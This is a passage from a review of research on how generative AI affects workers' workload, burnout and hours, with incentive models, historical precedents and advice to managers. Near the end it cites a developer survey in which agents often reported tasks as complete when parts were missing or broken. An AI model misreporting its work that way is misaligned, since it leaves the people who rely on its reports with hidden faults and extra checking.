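| People with brain fry | 120 | 20 | 140 (14%) |
| Share of them who want to quit | 37% | 16% | 34% |
| Share of everyone else who want to quit | 37% | 16% | 25% |

The company-wide figures match the published ones, but among people with similar jobs, those with brain fry are no more likely to want to leave than those without it. The company-wide difference appears only because most people with brain fry have overloaded jobs. This employer would keep more staff by reducing workloads than by limiting AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing people with similar workloads, but only if they have measured workload well.

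The gap is also uncertain because few people reported brain fry. Even if all 1,488 respondents used AI, only about 208 would have reported it, and the nine-point difference would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 points. The error figures depend on people noticing and admitting their own mistakes, and people who feel foggy may notice more of their mistakes or assume they made more.

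### Where AI use went with less burnout

In the same survey, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 percent lower. The researchers included this finding in their argument, and according to BCG's online summary of the article, AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it leaves time for creative work. Rogelberg's article omitted the finding and ran under a headline that described AI as making workers "more exhausted, not more productive". Axios reported that handing repetitive tasks to AI could reduce brain fry, whereas ITPro reported that the researchers had found it reduced burnout but not necessarily mental fatigue.

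Both findings can be true of the same person. A payroll clerk who gives her data entry to an AI agent may like her job more, yet finish the day tired from checking the agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, 83 percent agreed that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents agreed with this and also rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. More respondents gave that rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written than to any other activity.

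BCG (2026) reported similarly mixed results in a later survey. Two-thirds of regular AI users said they were more satisfied with their jobs, and 41 percent reported a higher mental load. At least 8 percent must therefore have reported both, and the overlap could be much larger.

These results complicate Ye's warning, since an employee can be more tired each day without moving closer to burnout. But people who can hand their dull tasks to AI may already have had more control over their work, which could explain some of their lower burnout.

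### Public employees and higher expectations

Ye's cycle depends on people expecting more from colleagues who use AI. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) asked about this directly in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*. In March 2025, the month before Ye's fieldwork began, they surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. About a third of the respondents worked in education and a fifth in healthcare.

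Among AI users, 79 percent said that generative AI had improved their productivity, but only 29 percent said it had increased what was expected of them. So at least half of the users felt more productive without noticing higher expectations, which suggests that faster work does not always start the cycle. Two-thirds also said AI freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work.

More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20 percent of users in each of the other regions. South Africans made up about 30 percent of the generative AI users in the sample, and without them the overall figure would have been below 20 percent.

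One possible reason is that South African employers knew more about what their staff were doing. Just over half of the South African respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. In the European Union, 65 percent of respondents used generative AI themselves, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted it, so many managers there may not have known how much time it saved. However, the South African respondents were also younger and more likely to be supervisors or to work in technology, and Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the results to correct for this.

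In the survey, nearly half of the users in technology and digital services said that expectations had risen, compared with around 20 percent in other professions. In the Berkeley study, Ye may therefore have observed the cycle in one of the industries where it is most common. The survey respondents were volunteers from an online panel who reported what they felt others expected of them, so their answers don't show whether they did more work or became more tired.

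### Workslop and the colleagues who repair it

People's use of AI can create more work for their colleagues, as it did for the engineers in the Berkeley study. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but is unhelpful, incomplete or wrong, so that somebody else has to interpret, correct or redo it. They wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

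BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that 40 percent of the American desk workers surveyed believed they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each case, about 20 minutes more than if the sender had done the work without AI. If a sender uses AI to spend ten minutes on a report that would otherwise have taken 91, he saves 81 minutes but his colleague loses 111, a net loss of half an hour. A survey of senders would record only the 81 minutes saved.

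The total burden is smaller than these cases suggest. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) cite slightly different figures from the research: 38 percent of workers receive workslop, and those workers spend 3.4 hours a month on it. That averages about 18 minutes a week across all workers. American workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues reported saving at least 58 minutes a week on average, although they answered a year later, when the tools had improved.

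Recipients can also mistake ordinary poor work for workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote poor memos and slide decks long before AI, and someone who dislikes a report may blame a chatbot that its author never used. But 53 percent of respondents admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop, which is harder to attribute to a grudge against colleagues.

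Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when colleagues send them AI-assisted work. About 64 percent said the sender should read and check it first. "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" one wrote. About 19 percent described senders shifting work onto the recipient. The question wasn't about whether this had happened to them, so the figure doesn't show how common it was.

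Managers may have this problem more often than others, since 54 percent of them reported receiving workslop, compared with 38.5 percent of non-managers. Recipients mostly said they felt annoyed or frustrated, which is much less severe than burnout.

### Studies that question the same workers again

Most studies of AI and burnout survey people only once. Fang, Han and Ma (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, reviewed 43 studies published up to March 2026, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its parts. Only three were randomised, all in healthcare.

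One of these trials gave 66 health practitioners an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. Groups received it at different times, in random order, a design that would also have suited the company in the Berkeley study. Practitioners felt less exhausted and less detached from other people when they had the scribe. Another trial compared two scribes and found that burnout fell with both, but it had no group without a scribe. The third tested an AI-tailored programme for nurses. These are good results for AI that removes a tedious task, but a scribe doesn't encourage doctors to take on work from other professions.

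Wang and Li surveyed 313 Chinese employees who used AI for ordinary office work, then surveyed them again a month later. People who used AI more in the first survey had slightly higher burnout in the second, even after accounting for how burned out they had been at the start. Adding AI use to the statistical model raised the share of variation in later burnout that it explained only from 73.6 to 74.5 percent.

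The link was strongest for people's sense of doing their job well and was not statistically clear for exhaustion. That differs from Ye's prediction that people tire because they do too much. Burned-out employees also tended to use AI more a month later, perhaps to save effort, although this result weakened when Wang and Li analysed the data another way. If the pattern is real, a one-off survey could find more burnout among AI users even if AI had not caused it.

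The largest of these studies found no general effect on exhaustion. Savolainen and colleagues surveyed 2,109 Finnish workers in autumn 2024 and most of them again in spring and autumn 2025. Daily AI users were no more exhausted than other workers, and people's exhaustion did not detectably change when they started or stopped using AI daily. But only about 290 people in each survey were daily users, and those who dropped out of the study had been somewhat more exhausted at the start.

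Workers who often compared themselves with others were more exhausted, whether or not they used AI. Among those who did so more than average, exhaustion also rose slightly with greater AI use. The researchers had not planned this test, so the result may be due to chance, but it fits Ye's observation that employees felt pressure when they saw colleagues doing more.

The Finnish survey measured how often people used AI and which kinds of tool they used, but not how much supervision the tools needed. It therefore couldn't distinguish someone who had a chatbot correct her emails every day from someone who spent every day checking the work of five agents. Testing Ye's warning would require tracking burnout from before people began supervising agents until a year or more afterwards, and none of these studies did that.

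## Why saved time may become more work, and when it does not

Someone who finishes a task early could rest, go home or start another task. Economists, sociologists and historians have proposed several reasons why people choose more work, some long before generative AI existed. Their explanations differ on who should work more, so researchers can partly test them against one another.

### Effort under incentive pay

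Jiang and colleagues base their explanation on a 1987 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the model, an employer wants effort but can observe only output, which also depends on luck. Output is *θe* plus noise with mean zero and variance *σ²*, where *e* is the worker's effort and *θ* is the output per unit of effort. The employer pays a fixed sum *α* plus a share *β* of output. Holmström and Milgrom showed that no more complicated contract would do better under their assumptions.

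Effort costs the worker *ce²*/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She also dislikes unpredictable pay, and if her risk aversion is *r*, the uncertainty costs her *rβ²σ²*/2. Her net benefit from the job is therefore

*α* + *βθe* − *ce²*/2 − *rβ²σ²*/2.

One more unit of effort raises her expected pay by *βθ* and her effort cost by *ce*. She stops where the two are equal, so *e* = *βθ*/*c*.

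The employer has to make the job as attractive as her next best option, and can adjust *α* to do exactly that. The employer therefore gains most from the *β* that maximises the total value of the job, *θe* − *ce²*/2 − *rβ²σ²*/2. Substituting *e* = *βθ*/*c* turns this into

*βθ²*/*c* − *β²θ²*/(2*c*) − *rβ²σ²*/2.

It is largest where *θ²*/*c* − *βθ²*/*c* − *rβσ²* = 0, so *β* = *θ²*/(*θ²* + *rcσ²*).

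The table shows the results when *c* and *r* are both 1.

| Case | *θ* | *σ²* | Share of output, *β* | Effort, *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI makes effort more productive | 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| The same, but the share stays fixed | 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AI makes effort easier to measure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Higher productivity raises effort in two ways. Each unit of effort earns the worker more, which would raise her effort to 0.75 even if her share stayed the same. The employer also benefits from offering her a larger share, which raises her effort further, to 1.04. Jiang and colleagues' printed formula for *β* omits the second effect because it leaves out *θ*, so it is correct only when *θ* is 1. Higher productivity still raises effort under that formula.

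Closer monitoring also leads to more effort. If software measures a worker's contribution more accurately, luck affects her pay less, so the employer can tie more of her pay to output without compensating her as much for risk.

The units are arbitrary, so the model doesn't predict that AI would double anyone's hours. But it shows that a worker can put in more effort without being better off. If her next best option is worth nothing to her, her expected pay rises from 0.25 to 0.78 when *θ* goes from 1 to 1.5, and the increase only just covers her extra effort and risk. The employer keeps the rest of the gain.

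AI can also reduce *θ*, because the worker's own effort may add less if a chatbot does most of a job well by itself. With *θ* at 0.75, her effort would fall to 0.27.

Few office workers receive an explicit share of what they produce, but a chance of promotion or a fear of dismissal can have a similar effect. Someone with a fixed target gains nothing by exceeding it, so *β* is effectively zero once she has met it. She would then rest, as the researchers behind the Korean survey suspect many employees did. Nobody has reported how the company in the Berkeley study paid or promoted people, so the model is hard to apply there.

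### When workers take the gain as leisure

Bargaining power does not affect effort in this basic model. A worker who can demand a better deal gets a higher *α*, but each unit of effort still earns her the same amount. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an income effect to the model, meaning that people usually want more free time as they become better off.

Suppose a worker has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and wants to maximize her income multiplied by her free hours. At $30 an hour with no other income, she works 40 hours. If she can bargain for an extra $300 a week in fixed pay, she works 35. A colleague who uses the same AI but has no power to bargain still works 40.

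Jiang and colleagues also expect longer hours where companies compete hard for customers. These companies pass the gains from AI on to customers through lower prices or better service, which leaves less to share with workers. But lower prices can also keep AI from giving workers a new financial reason to work longer. If AI lets a translator finish twice as many pages an hour and competition halves the price per page, she earns the same per hour as before. The model alone can't determine which effect is larger.

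### Why AI could lead people to make less effort

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) predicts nearly the opposite. In their model, a worker chooses between high effort, which always produces good work, and low effort, which produces it only sometimes. The employer can't see which she chose and can't fine her for poor work, so the only way to motivate her is to pay more for good work.

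Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both high and low effort easier for the worker, especially low effort. For example, a chatbot might draft a passable report in minutes, but checking every claim in it would still take an afternoon.

Suppose a worker needs *H* in pay to make up for high effort and *L* to make up for low effort. High effort always produces good work, while low effort produces it with probability *q*. If the employer pays *w* for good work, the worker is left with *w* − *H* if she tries hard and, on average, *qw* − *L* if she doesn't. She will try hard only if *w* is at least (*H* − *L*)/(1 − *q*). When AI widens the gap between *H* and *L*, the employer has to pay more for the same effort.

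In this invented example, good work is worth 10 to the employer, low effort succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the worker's best alternative is worth 0.8 to her.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of high effort to the worker | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Cost of low effort to the worker | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Payment needed to motivate high effort | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Employer's profit with high effort | 5.0 | 4.0 |
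| Pay for a low-effort job | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Employer's profit with low effort | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Before AI, the employer earns more by paying for high effort, but with AI it earns more by accepting low effort and cutting pay. Both end up worse off, since profit falls from 5 to 4.8 and the worker's benefit, after subtracting her effort, falls from 2 to 0.8. The employer might prefer that nobody used AI, but employees can use chatbots without telling anyone, and each gains by doing so as long as pay stays the same.

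Fahn and colleagues call the two kinds of position good jobs and bad jobs. Bad jobs are more standardised and leave less to the worker's judgement. Employers are most likely to switch to bad jobs where workers have few alternatives and will accept low pay. The switch can spread, because employers who earn less from good jobs advertise fewer vacancies, which weakens workers' alternatives further.

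The two models also differ on how AI affects an employer's ability to judge effort. Jiang and colleagues expect AI to make effort easier to measure. In Fahn and colleagues' model, good work becomes a less reliable sign of effort. For example, a manager can no longer assume that a polished report took its author all week. Both could happen in one company if managers monitor some tasks closely and see only the finished product of others.

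The prediction depends on the assumption that AI helps more with low effort than with high effort. Fahn and colleagues support this assumption with studies in which AI helped weaker performers most, including in writing and customer support. But those studies compare different people, while the assumption is about the same person working with more or less effort. AI also seems to have made ambitious work easier for the product managers in the Berkeley study, since it let them build things they could not have built before.

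Effort in this model could also mean care rather than time. Someone in a bad job might still spend 40 hours a week producing passable reports, so the model is compatible with long days.

### Unpaid time on enjoyable work

Both of these models assume that workers would rather avoid effort. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) instead considers workers who enjoy some of their tasks and choose to spend unpaid time on them. It studies O-ring jobs, in which one badly done task can spoil the value of all the others.

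An employer in Gans's model can pay for a complete set of tasks, or pay for a minimum amount of time on each and leave workers free to add more. Gans finds that the wage bill is the same whenever both contracts can produce the same division of time, even though the second brings in unpaid work. For example, one employer might pay $30 an hour for 40 hours, and another $40 an hour for 30 hours, to which the worker adds 10 unpaid hours. Both pay $1,200 for 40 hours of work. The second employer presumably can't offer less, because the worker would then prefer the first job.

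A contract with a paid minimum can't stop a worker from spending longer on an enjoyable task than the employer would like. Gans shows that this gives the employer another reason to automate the task, which is to keep workers from spending too much time on it. He calls this containment. A salary that covers a detailed enough set of tasks avoids the problem.

The first step of this model closely resembles the voluntary extra work that Ye described to Counts. The model also shows why an employer might not welcome that work. For example, a product manager who loves building prototypes may spend more time on them than the company would like.

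Automation in Gans's model can take an enjoyable task away from workers, whereas AI gave the product managers a new one. The model is also better at explaining how extra work can start than why it continues, since enjoyment can't explain why the engineers spent more time correcting colleagues' code or why people kept up a pace that had begun to tire them.

His model helps explain why records of paid hours, such as those in Denmark, might miss extra work, since two jobs with the same payroll records can differ in how long people work and what they work on.

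### Household appliances and rising standards

In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, the historian Cowan (1976) examined how housework changed for middle-class American women as their homes acquired electricity, washing machines and gas stoves, mainly in the 1920s. The women had no employer and earned no wage for this work. Cowan drew mainly on articles and advertisements in women's magazines, along with censuses and time-use surveys.

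The appliances made many chores easier. With an electric iron, nobody had to keep a stove burning on a hot day, and one magazine writer estimated that getting rid of the coal stove halved the work of cleaning a kitchen. Yet housewives with modern conveniences did not spend less time on housework. In Oregon in 1928, farm wives spent 61 hours a week on it, and town wives, who were more likely to have electricity, spent 63.4. A study just after the Second World War found that housewives spent about 61 hours a week on farms and 81 in large cities. Cowan also cites a review of studies from 1920 to 1970, in which the hours of housewives without paid jobs hardly changed.

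One of Cowan's reasons is that families lost their helpers. The number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew. There had been one servant for every 11 households, and now there was one for every 17. Unmarried daughters and aunts, who had helped without pay, found jobs outside the home. The housewife took over the work that servants and relatives had done.

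She also took on new tasks. Mothers had fewer children but now sterilised bottles, weighed babies daily and drove children to music lessons. A new bathroom was another room to clean. Families probably also washed their clothes and sheets more often. If a machine halves the time per load, a household that washes more than twice as many loads will spend longer on laundry. Cowan thought standards had probably risen but admitted she could not prove it, because people rarely record how often they change the sheets.

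Guner, by contrast, emphasises the "enormous amount of time" that household equipment saves. Both views can be right. If a housewife worked the same hours as before but no longer had a maid, the household as a whole spent less time on housework, because the machines had saved the maid's labour. Similarly, if an employer doesn't replace a departing employee because everyone else has AI, total hours could fall without any relief for those who remain.

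Cowan was unsure whether appliances let families manage without servants or a shortage of servants led families to buy appliances, and she suspected that each encouraged the other. She also suggested, as a hypothesis, that advertisers encouraged the changes by making women feel guilty about dirty sinks and underweight babies. The time studies are limited too, because farm and city households differed in more than their appliances.

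Her history closely resembles the Berkeley study in one respect. Work that several people had once done fell to one person with better tools, and that person's job became less specialised. But housewives could not leave at six o'clock or ask a manager to hire someone. An employer can limit how far standards rise for its workers, which no one could do for housewives.

### Email at any hour

Mobile email is a closer precedent, because the professionals who adopted it had considerable freedom over how they worked. *CrackBerries*, an early study by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, draws on 69 interviews. The interviewees included all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm and eight spouses, and most of the others worked in investment. The device they discussed was typically a BlackBerry, an early smartphone used mainly for email.

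Users said that checking messages on the device relieved stress, because they could catch problems early and decide when to respond. They did not describe it as a leash, even though they expected others to read their messages within hours and felt growing pressure to be available themselves. They didn't connect that pressure with their own use of the device.

In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) found that each person who answered email in the evening gained some flexibility, but also added to the group's expectation of evening replies. As that expectation grew, people found it harder to disconnect. They had chosen to work anywhere and at any time, and ended up working "everywhere/all the time". The finding is about availability and doesn't show how many more hours they worked.

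One person can't easily reverse this. If a lawyer stops answering at night while her colleagues continue, clients may conclude that she is less committed. She might prefer that everyone stopped, but keep answering as long as the others do. In Gans's model, by contrast, a worker who spends extra time on a task because she enjoys it can stop adding time when she tires of it.

The outcome also depends on the group. *Understanding the BlackBerry*, Mazmanian's doctoral thesis (2009), followed two departments of one footwear and clothing company for over three years after they received BlackBerrys. The in-house lawyers turned constant access into an obligation, while the travelling sales staff gained autonomy and personal time. The two groups differed in what they thought clients, colleagues and superiors expected of them, and in how well constant availability suited their idea of the job.

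A chatbot's message, unlike a colleague's email, can go unanswered without keeping anyone waiting. Someone who sends a prompt at nine in the evening puts no pressure on anyone unless other people see the result. The email precedent therefore applies best where AI output reaches colleagues quickly, as it did when product managers at the company in the Berkeley study sent engineers code to review.

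### Who should work more

The explanations can all be partly true, but they point to different people.

| Explanation | Who should do more | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive pay | People who gain from extra output, if AI makes their effort more productive or easier to measure | People with fixed targets or strong bargaining power |
| Cheaper low effort | Nobody | People with few other job options, who should make less effort |
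| Enjoyable tasks | People who can choose their tasks and find that AI opens up ones they like | People with dull or tightly assigned work |
| Lost helpers and higher standards | People who take over work from colleagues whom nobody replaces | People whose team and standards stay the same |
| Shared expectations | People whose colleagues visibly do more with AI | People who use AI alone or unnoticed |

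The evidence for the incentive model is mixed. The model predicts higher pay as well as more effort, and Jiang and colleagues found that hourly pay rose where AI complemented people's work. Within an occupation, moving from the lower to the upper quartile on their measure was associated with about 2.3 percent higher pay. They also found a link between AI surveillance and longer hours among employees but not the self-employed, as the model predicts.

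Their results on competition are less clear. The link between complementary AI and hours was about half as strong where workers had many possible employers, but this difference was only marginally significant. The link disappeared in industries dominated by a few sellers, as the income effect would predict, but a second measure of competition between sellers showed no clear difference.

Jiang and colleagues also used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Within the same company and year, employees in occupations at the upper quartile of AI exposure earned about $800 a year more than those at the lower quartile, but rated the company about 0.03 stars lower. The difference in ratings is too small to suggest that AI made people miserable, but higher pay without higher ratings is consistent with the model's prediction that the extra pay may do little more than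 compensate for harder work.

Fahn and colleagues' model predicts that incentive pay should become less common in jobs where workers have weak alternatives, and that pay differences between people doing the same job should shrink. Researchers could check both predictions with payroll records, but none of the workload studies has done so. Jobs broadened at the company in the Berkeley study and at some of Anthropic's customers, which is the opposite of what the model predicts for bad jobs, but many of those employees had skills that other employers wanted. Call centres or data-entry firms would provide a fairer test.

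Gans's explanation is also largely untested. To test it, researchers would need to record how much people enjoy each task and how much unpaid time they spend on it, and no study of AI and workload has done both. In the Korean survey, saving time was associated with a larger rise in job satisfaction than producing more was, so many workers may not find extra output rewarding in itself.

Having fewer coworkers probably doesn't explain the longer workdays in the American diaries. Jiang and colleagues found no link between an occupation's AI exposure and its employment from 2004 to 2023, although they left out technology companies. Two-thirds of the companies Anthropic interviewed in 2026 said they were hiring less because of AI, so this explanation may be more relevant now.

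The explanation based on shared expectations has the most direct support, mainly from the Northeastern University survey, in which widespread AI use at a workplace was linked to higher demands from employers. The Copilot experiment is also consistent with this explanation, but neither result rules out other causes.

To help find out whether employees build prototypes mainly because they enjoy it or because they want to keep up with one another, a company could, for example, ask some teams to submit prototypes privately and discuss them only at a monthly meeting. Those teams should continue at about the same rate if enjoyment was the main reason, but build fewer if they were trying to keep up.

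## What the researchers advise managers to do

Ranganathan and Ye advise companies to develop an "AI practice", a set of norms for when and how people use AI and when work stops. Ye described it to Counts as intentional about "the rhythm and boundaries of AI-enabled work". Its three parts are pauses before major decisions, a planned sequence for updates and focused work, and protected time with colleagues. According to heise, the researchers also want companies to decide consciously when to widen jobs.

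Ranganathan and Ye did not test this advice. They suggested it after watching the problems develop, and nobody has reported that the company tried it. Any evidence that it works has to come from other research, much of it about email and phones.

### Why self-control may not be enough

The researchers think that asking employees to regulate themselves doesn't work, according to iStart's technology news article *AI's hidden catch*. Temptation is one likely reason, since the people Willison knows who lose sleep over "just one more prompt" presumably know they should stop. Employees also rarely thought of small prompts as work, which makes this extra work hard for them to notice and limit.

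Even someone with perfect self-control would face other people's expectations. Dana, the invented product manager, would stand out if she cut back to one prototype a week and her colleagues didn't.

Some people manage alone. One AI user interviewed for McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026) sets deadlines for himself and his AI. He finds this less tiring and thinks it gives better results. That can work for a task he controls, but it wouldn't stop his colleagues from sending him more work to review.

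### Pauses before major decisions

In an intentional pause, a team stops briefly before a major decision so that someone can raise a counterargument or explain how the choice serves the company's goals. Ye wants to make sure that "speed doesn't crowd out reflection".

A pause could limit task expansion as well as poor decisions. A product manager who builds something with AI no longer has to persuade an engineer that it is worthwhile. Sharon Gai, an AI expert interviewed in *Feeling Burned Out at Work?* (Rumage, 2026), says this kind of friction used to protect employees from work outside their normal responsibilities. A pause would restore a little of that friction.

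The pauses Ye described to Counts are for checking decisions, so they may not give anyone a rest, although ITPro described them as a way to ensure that staff have a break. A ten-minute pause for six people also uses an hour of work in total, and it achieves little if someone offers a token objection and everybody carries on.

A bigger limitation is that workload creep comes mostly from small decisions. A prompt sent at lunch is too minor to justify a meeting, and Dana's first prototype would hardly have seemed important enough either. A pause would have been more useful two months later, when her manager was about to plan the next quarter around two prototypes a week.

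An October 2026 experiment tested a similar idea on people working alone. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 Americans to write two business briefs with an AI assistant. Before the AI drafted the first brief, half of them, chosen at random, had to answer questions such as who would read it, what it should achieve and which points it should cover.

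| First brief | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The questions improved the briefs by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, according to an AI model that rated them all. Human raters, who read about a fifth of the briefs, found a larger improvement of 0.44 points. They also saw headings and other formatting, which the researchers had removed for the AI, so formatting may explain some of the difference.

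Nobody had the questions for the second brief, but the people who had answered them earlier still wrote slightly better briefs in about the same time as everyone else. A little practice at thinking first may have a lasting benefit, though the experiment shows one only for the next task.

These results support using pauses to improve work, but not to relieve strain. The questions added over 11 minutes, and people felt more rushed and found the AI less helpful. An employee who is already overstretched would probably feel worse unless she also did fewer tasks. The experiment also didn't test how well a counterargument from a colleague would work, since the questions came from software.

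Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft expect people to decline such help when it is optional. For the second brief, 40 percent of participants pasted large parts of the assignment into the AI as a prompt, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus. If people skip planning that easily, a company would probably have to build pauses into its schedule.

### Fewer interruptions

Sequencing is meant to reduce constant switching between tasks. Ye suggests that teams save non-urgent updates for set times, protect periods for focused work and move projects forward in phases, instead of reacting to each AI output as it appears.

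Checking on agents less often delays the work. With three agents that each take 15 minutes per task, a worker who responds immediately gets 12 results an hour. If she checks once an hour, she is interrupted only once but gets only three results, and each agent is idle for 45 minutes. She could give them longer tasks, but then a misunderstanding at the start would waste more work.

The closest workplace evidence is about email. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, studied a branch of a Dutch financial company that encouraged four teams to check email no more than three times a day for a month. Three other teams carried on as usual. The four teams reported less exhaustion at the end of the month, but the benefit had worn off two weeks later.

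Even the initial benefit is uncertain. Only 53 people completed the surveys at both the start and end of the month, and the company assigned teams by location instead of at random. After the researchers adjusted for people's earlier exhaustion, the difference was 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The study is more useful for showing how batching can fail. Batching helped less when people thought the company expected quick replies. Asked why they had not kept to the limit, 72 percent mentioned clients, 31 percent their own temptation and 28 percent colleagues. A team can agree not to expect instant replies from one another, but its clients aren't part of that agreement. AI agents might be easier to ignore than clients, because nobody is offended if an agent waits, but temptation could be a bigger problem.

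Other research on batching is also mixed. *The Effects of Smartphones on Well-Being* (2020), a review, describes a two-week experiment in which people who received phone notifications in three daily batches were happier and less stressed. But *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) reports that people felt productive but also anxious and lonely during 24 hours without notifications. Delaying updates for a few hours may be better than switching them off.

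Turning off notifications also doesn't stop people from interrupting themselves, which accounted for half of all interruptions in one study of office workers cited in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*. A programmer can silence every alert and still check her agents every five minutes. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than outside ones. It also cites estimates that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover if interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if interrupted while working on security or a program's overall design.

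Not everyone who uses AI switches tasks more often. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 26 percent of the developers surveyed said AI had increased their switching, 21 percent said it had reduced it and 53 percent noticed no change. One developer no longer left his work to search Google. Activity logs showed that switching rose slightly over time among AI users and fell slightly among non-users. Sequencing will therefore probably help people who supervise several agents more than those who occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

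### Time with colleagues

The third part, which the researchers call human grounding, means protecting time for check-ins, shared reflection and conversation. Ye wants to prevent work from becoming "entirely solo and tool-mediated". At the company she studied, people often got guidance from AI instead of colleagues and worked through breaks they might have spent together. Rumage adds that mistaken assumptions a colleague might notice can go unchecked when people work with AI.

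Other research offers some evidence of this problem. Kewenig and colleagues cite a two-year study in which programmers with an AI coding assistant spent more of their time coding and less on project management, which the researchers interpreted as a move from collaborative to independent work. This finding doesn't show that scheduled conversations would reverse the change or make anyone less tired.

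McGraw Hill reports that the survey found less brain fry among employees whose managers were intentional about using AI. This is encouraging for the AI practice as a whole, but such managers may also set more realistic deadlines or hire more staff, which could explain the difference. The result also doesn't show whether talking to colleagues helps by itself.

A check-in could easily become another meeting where people send prompts. It could also add to the pressure if everyone uses it to show what they have produced with AI. In the Finnish survey, workers who often compared themselves with others were more exhausted. A manager might do better to ask what people have stopped doing, or whose work took longer because of something a colleague made with AI.

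### One team's week

An invented example shows how the three parts might work together. Dana's team has three product managers and three engineers. By the third month, each product manager works 47 hours a week, including 12 hours on two prototypes and three hours on repairs. Each engineer works 42 hours, including two hours reviewing prototypes.

Their manager then introduces an AI practice. Every Monday, the team spends half an hour discussing the prototypes people want to build. Someone argues against each one, and the person proposing it explains which company goal it serves. The engineers do their reviews on two fixed afternoons, and people hold non-urgent evening messages until the morning. On Thursdays, everyone closes their laptop for half an hour to talk about how the week is going.

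The table shows what happens if the Monday discussions halve the number of prototypes, and what happens if the team approves them all.

| Per week (invented) | Before | Half the prototypes dropped | No prototypes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per product manager | 47 | 40.5 | 48 |
| Hours per engineer | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| After-hours messages, whole team | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks outside people's roles (prototypes) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
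| Review load, all engineers | 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If the team drops three prototypes, each product manager saves six hours of building and an hour and a half of repairs, and spends one hour in the new meetings. The engineers save an hour each on reviews but spend it in the meetings, so their week is no shorter. If the team drops nothing, everyone works an hour longer than before.

After-hours messages fall equally in both cases, because people send them the next morning. A manager who tracked only messages would think the practice had worked even if it had lengthened everyone's week. She could also ask people to keep a short diary for one week a month, recording their hours, work at home, and tasks they started or dropped.

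Review load should include the time people spend checking work from their own agents as well as from colleagues. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41 percent of developers said agents often reported tasks as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39 percent said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. A count of formal code reviews would not include the time they spent finding these faults.

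Managers should record all four signs for several weeks before changing anything. They would also do better to collect team totals than to rank individuals, because people who are ranked might work longer or hide some of their work.

### Staffing, targets and pay

The main objection to the AI practice is that pauses, batching and check-ins don't change how many people a company employs, how much it expects of them or what it rewards. Dana's team originally works 267 hours a week, 27 more than six people would work on 40-hour weeks. If the manager still wants six prototypes, rearranging the week won't remove the extra hours.

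The same problem could arise at the company in the Berkeley study, where employees took on work that might have justified hiring someone. If the company also bases pay and promotion on output, employees have a reason to skip the pauses, and those with little bargaining power may not feel able to refuse extra work. Landymore called the researchers' suggestion optimistic.

The researchers also advise companies to limit how far work expands. A team leader who can't hire can still introduce a Monday discussion about what work to drop. If the team can't find anything, she has a better case for asking senior managers for more staff or lower targets.

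Companies could also change the workload more directly.

Dana's team could limit the scope of its work by agreeing that product managers will build no more than one prototype a week and that engineers will write anything customers use. This would address workload creep without a weekly debate, although the team might lose some useful experiments. Sara Gutierrez, chief science officer at the assessment company SHL, told Rumage that managers should judge employees by their impact instead of their output. Employees would then have less reason to build prototypes that nobody needs, but impact is harder to measure and may take months to appear.

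The team spends 15 hours a week on reviews and repairs. Hiring a part-time engineer to do all of this work would cut each product manager's week to 44 hours and each existing engineer's to 40. This is the most expensive option, and the relief would not last if managers then asked for more prototypes.

A company could use the time AI saves to give people a shorter week at the same pay. That would return some of the gain directly to workers, but only if managers also expected less work. Otherwise people might finish the work at home, where the company wouldn't record it.

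### Guidance on saved time

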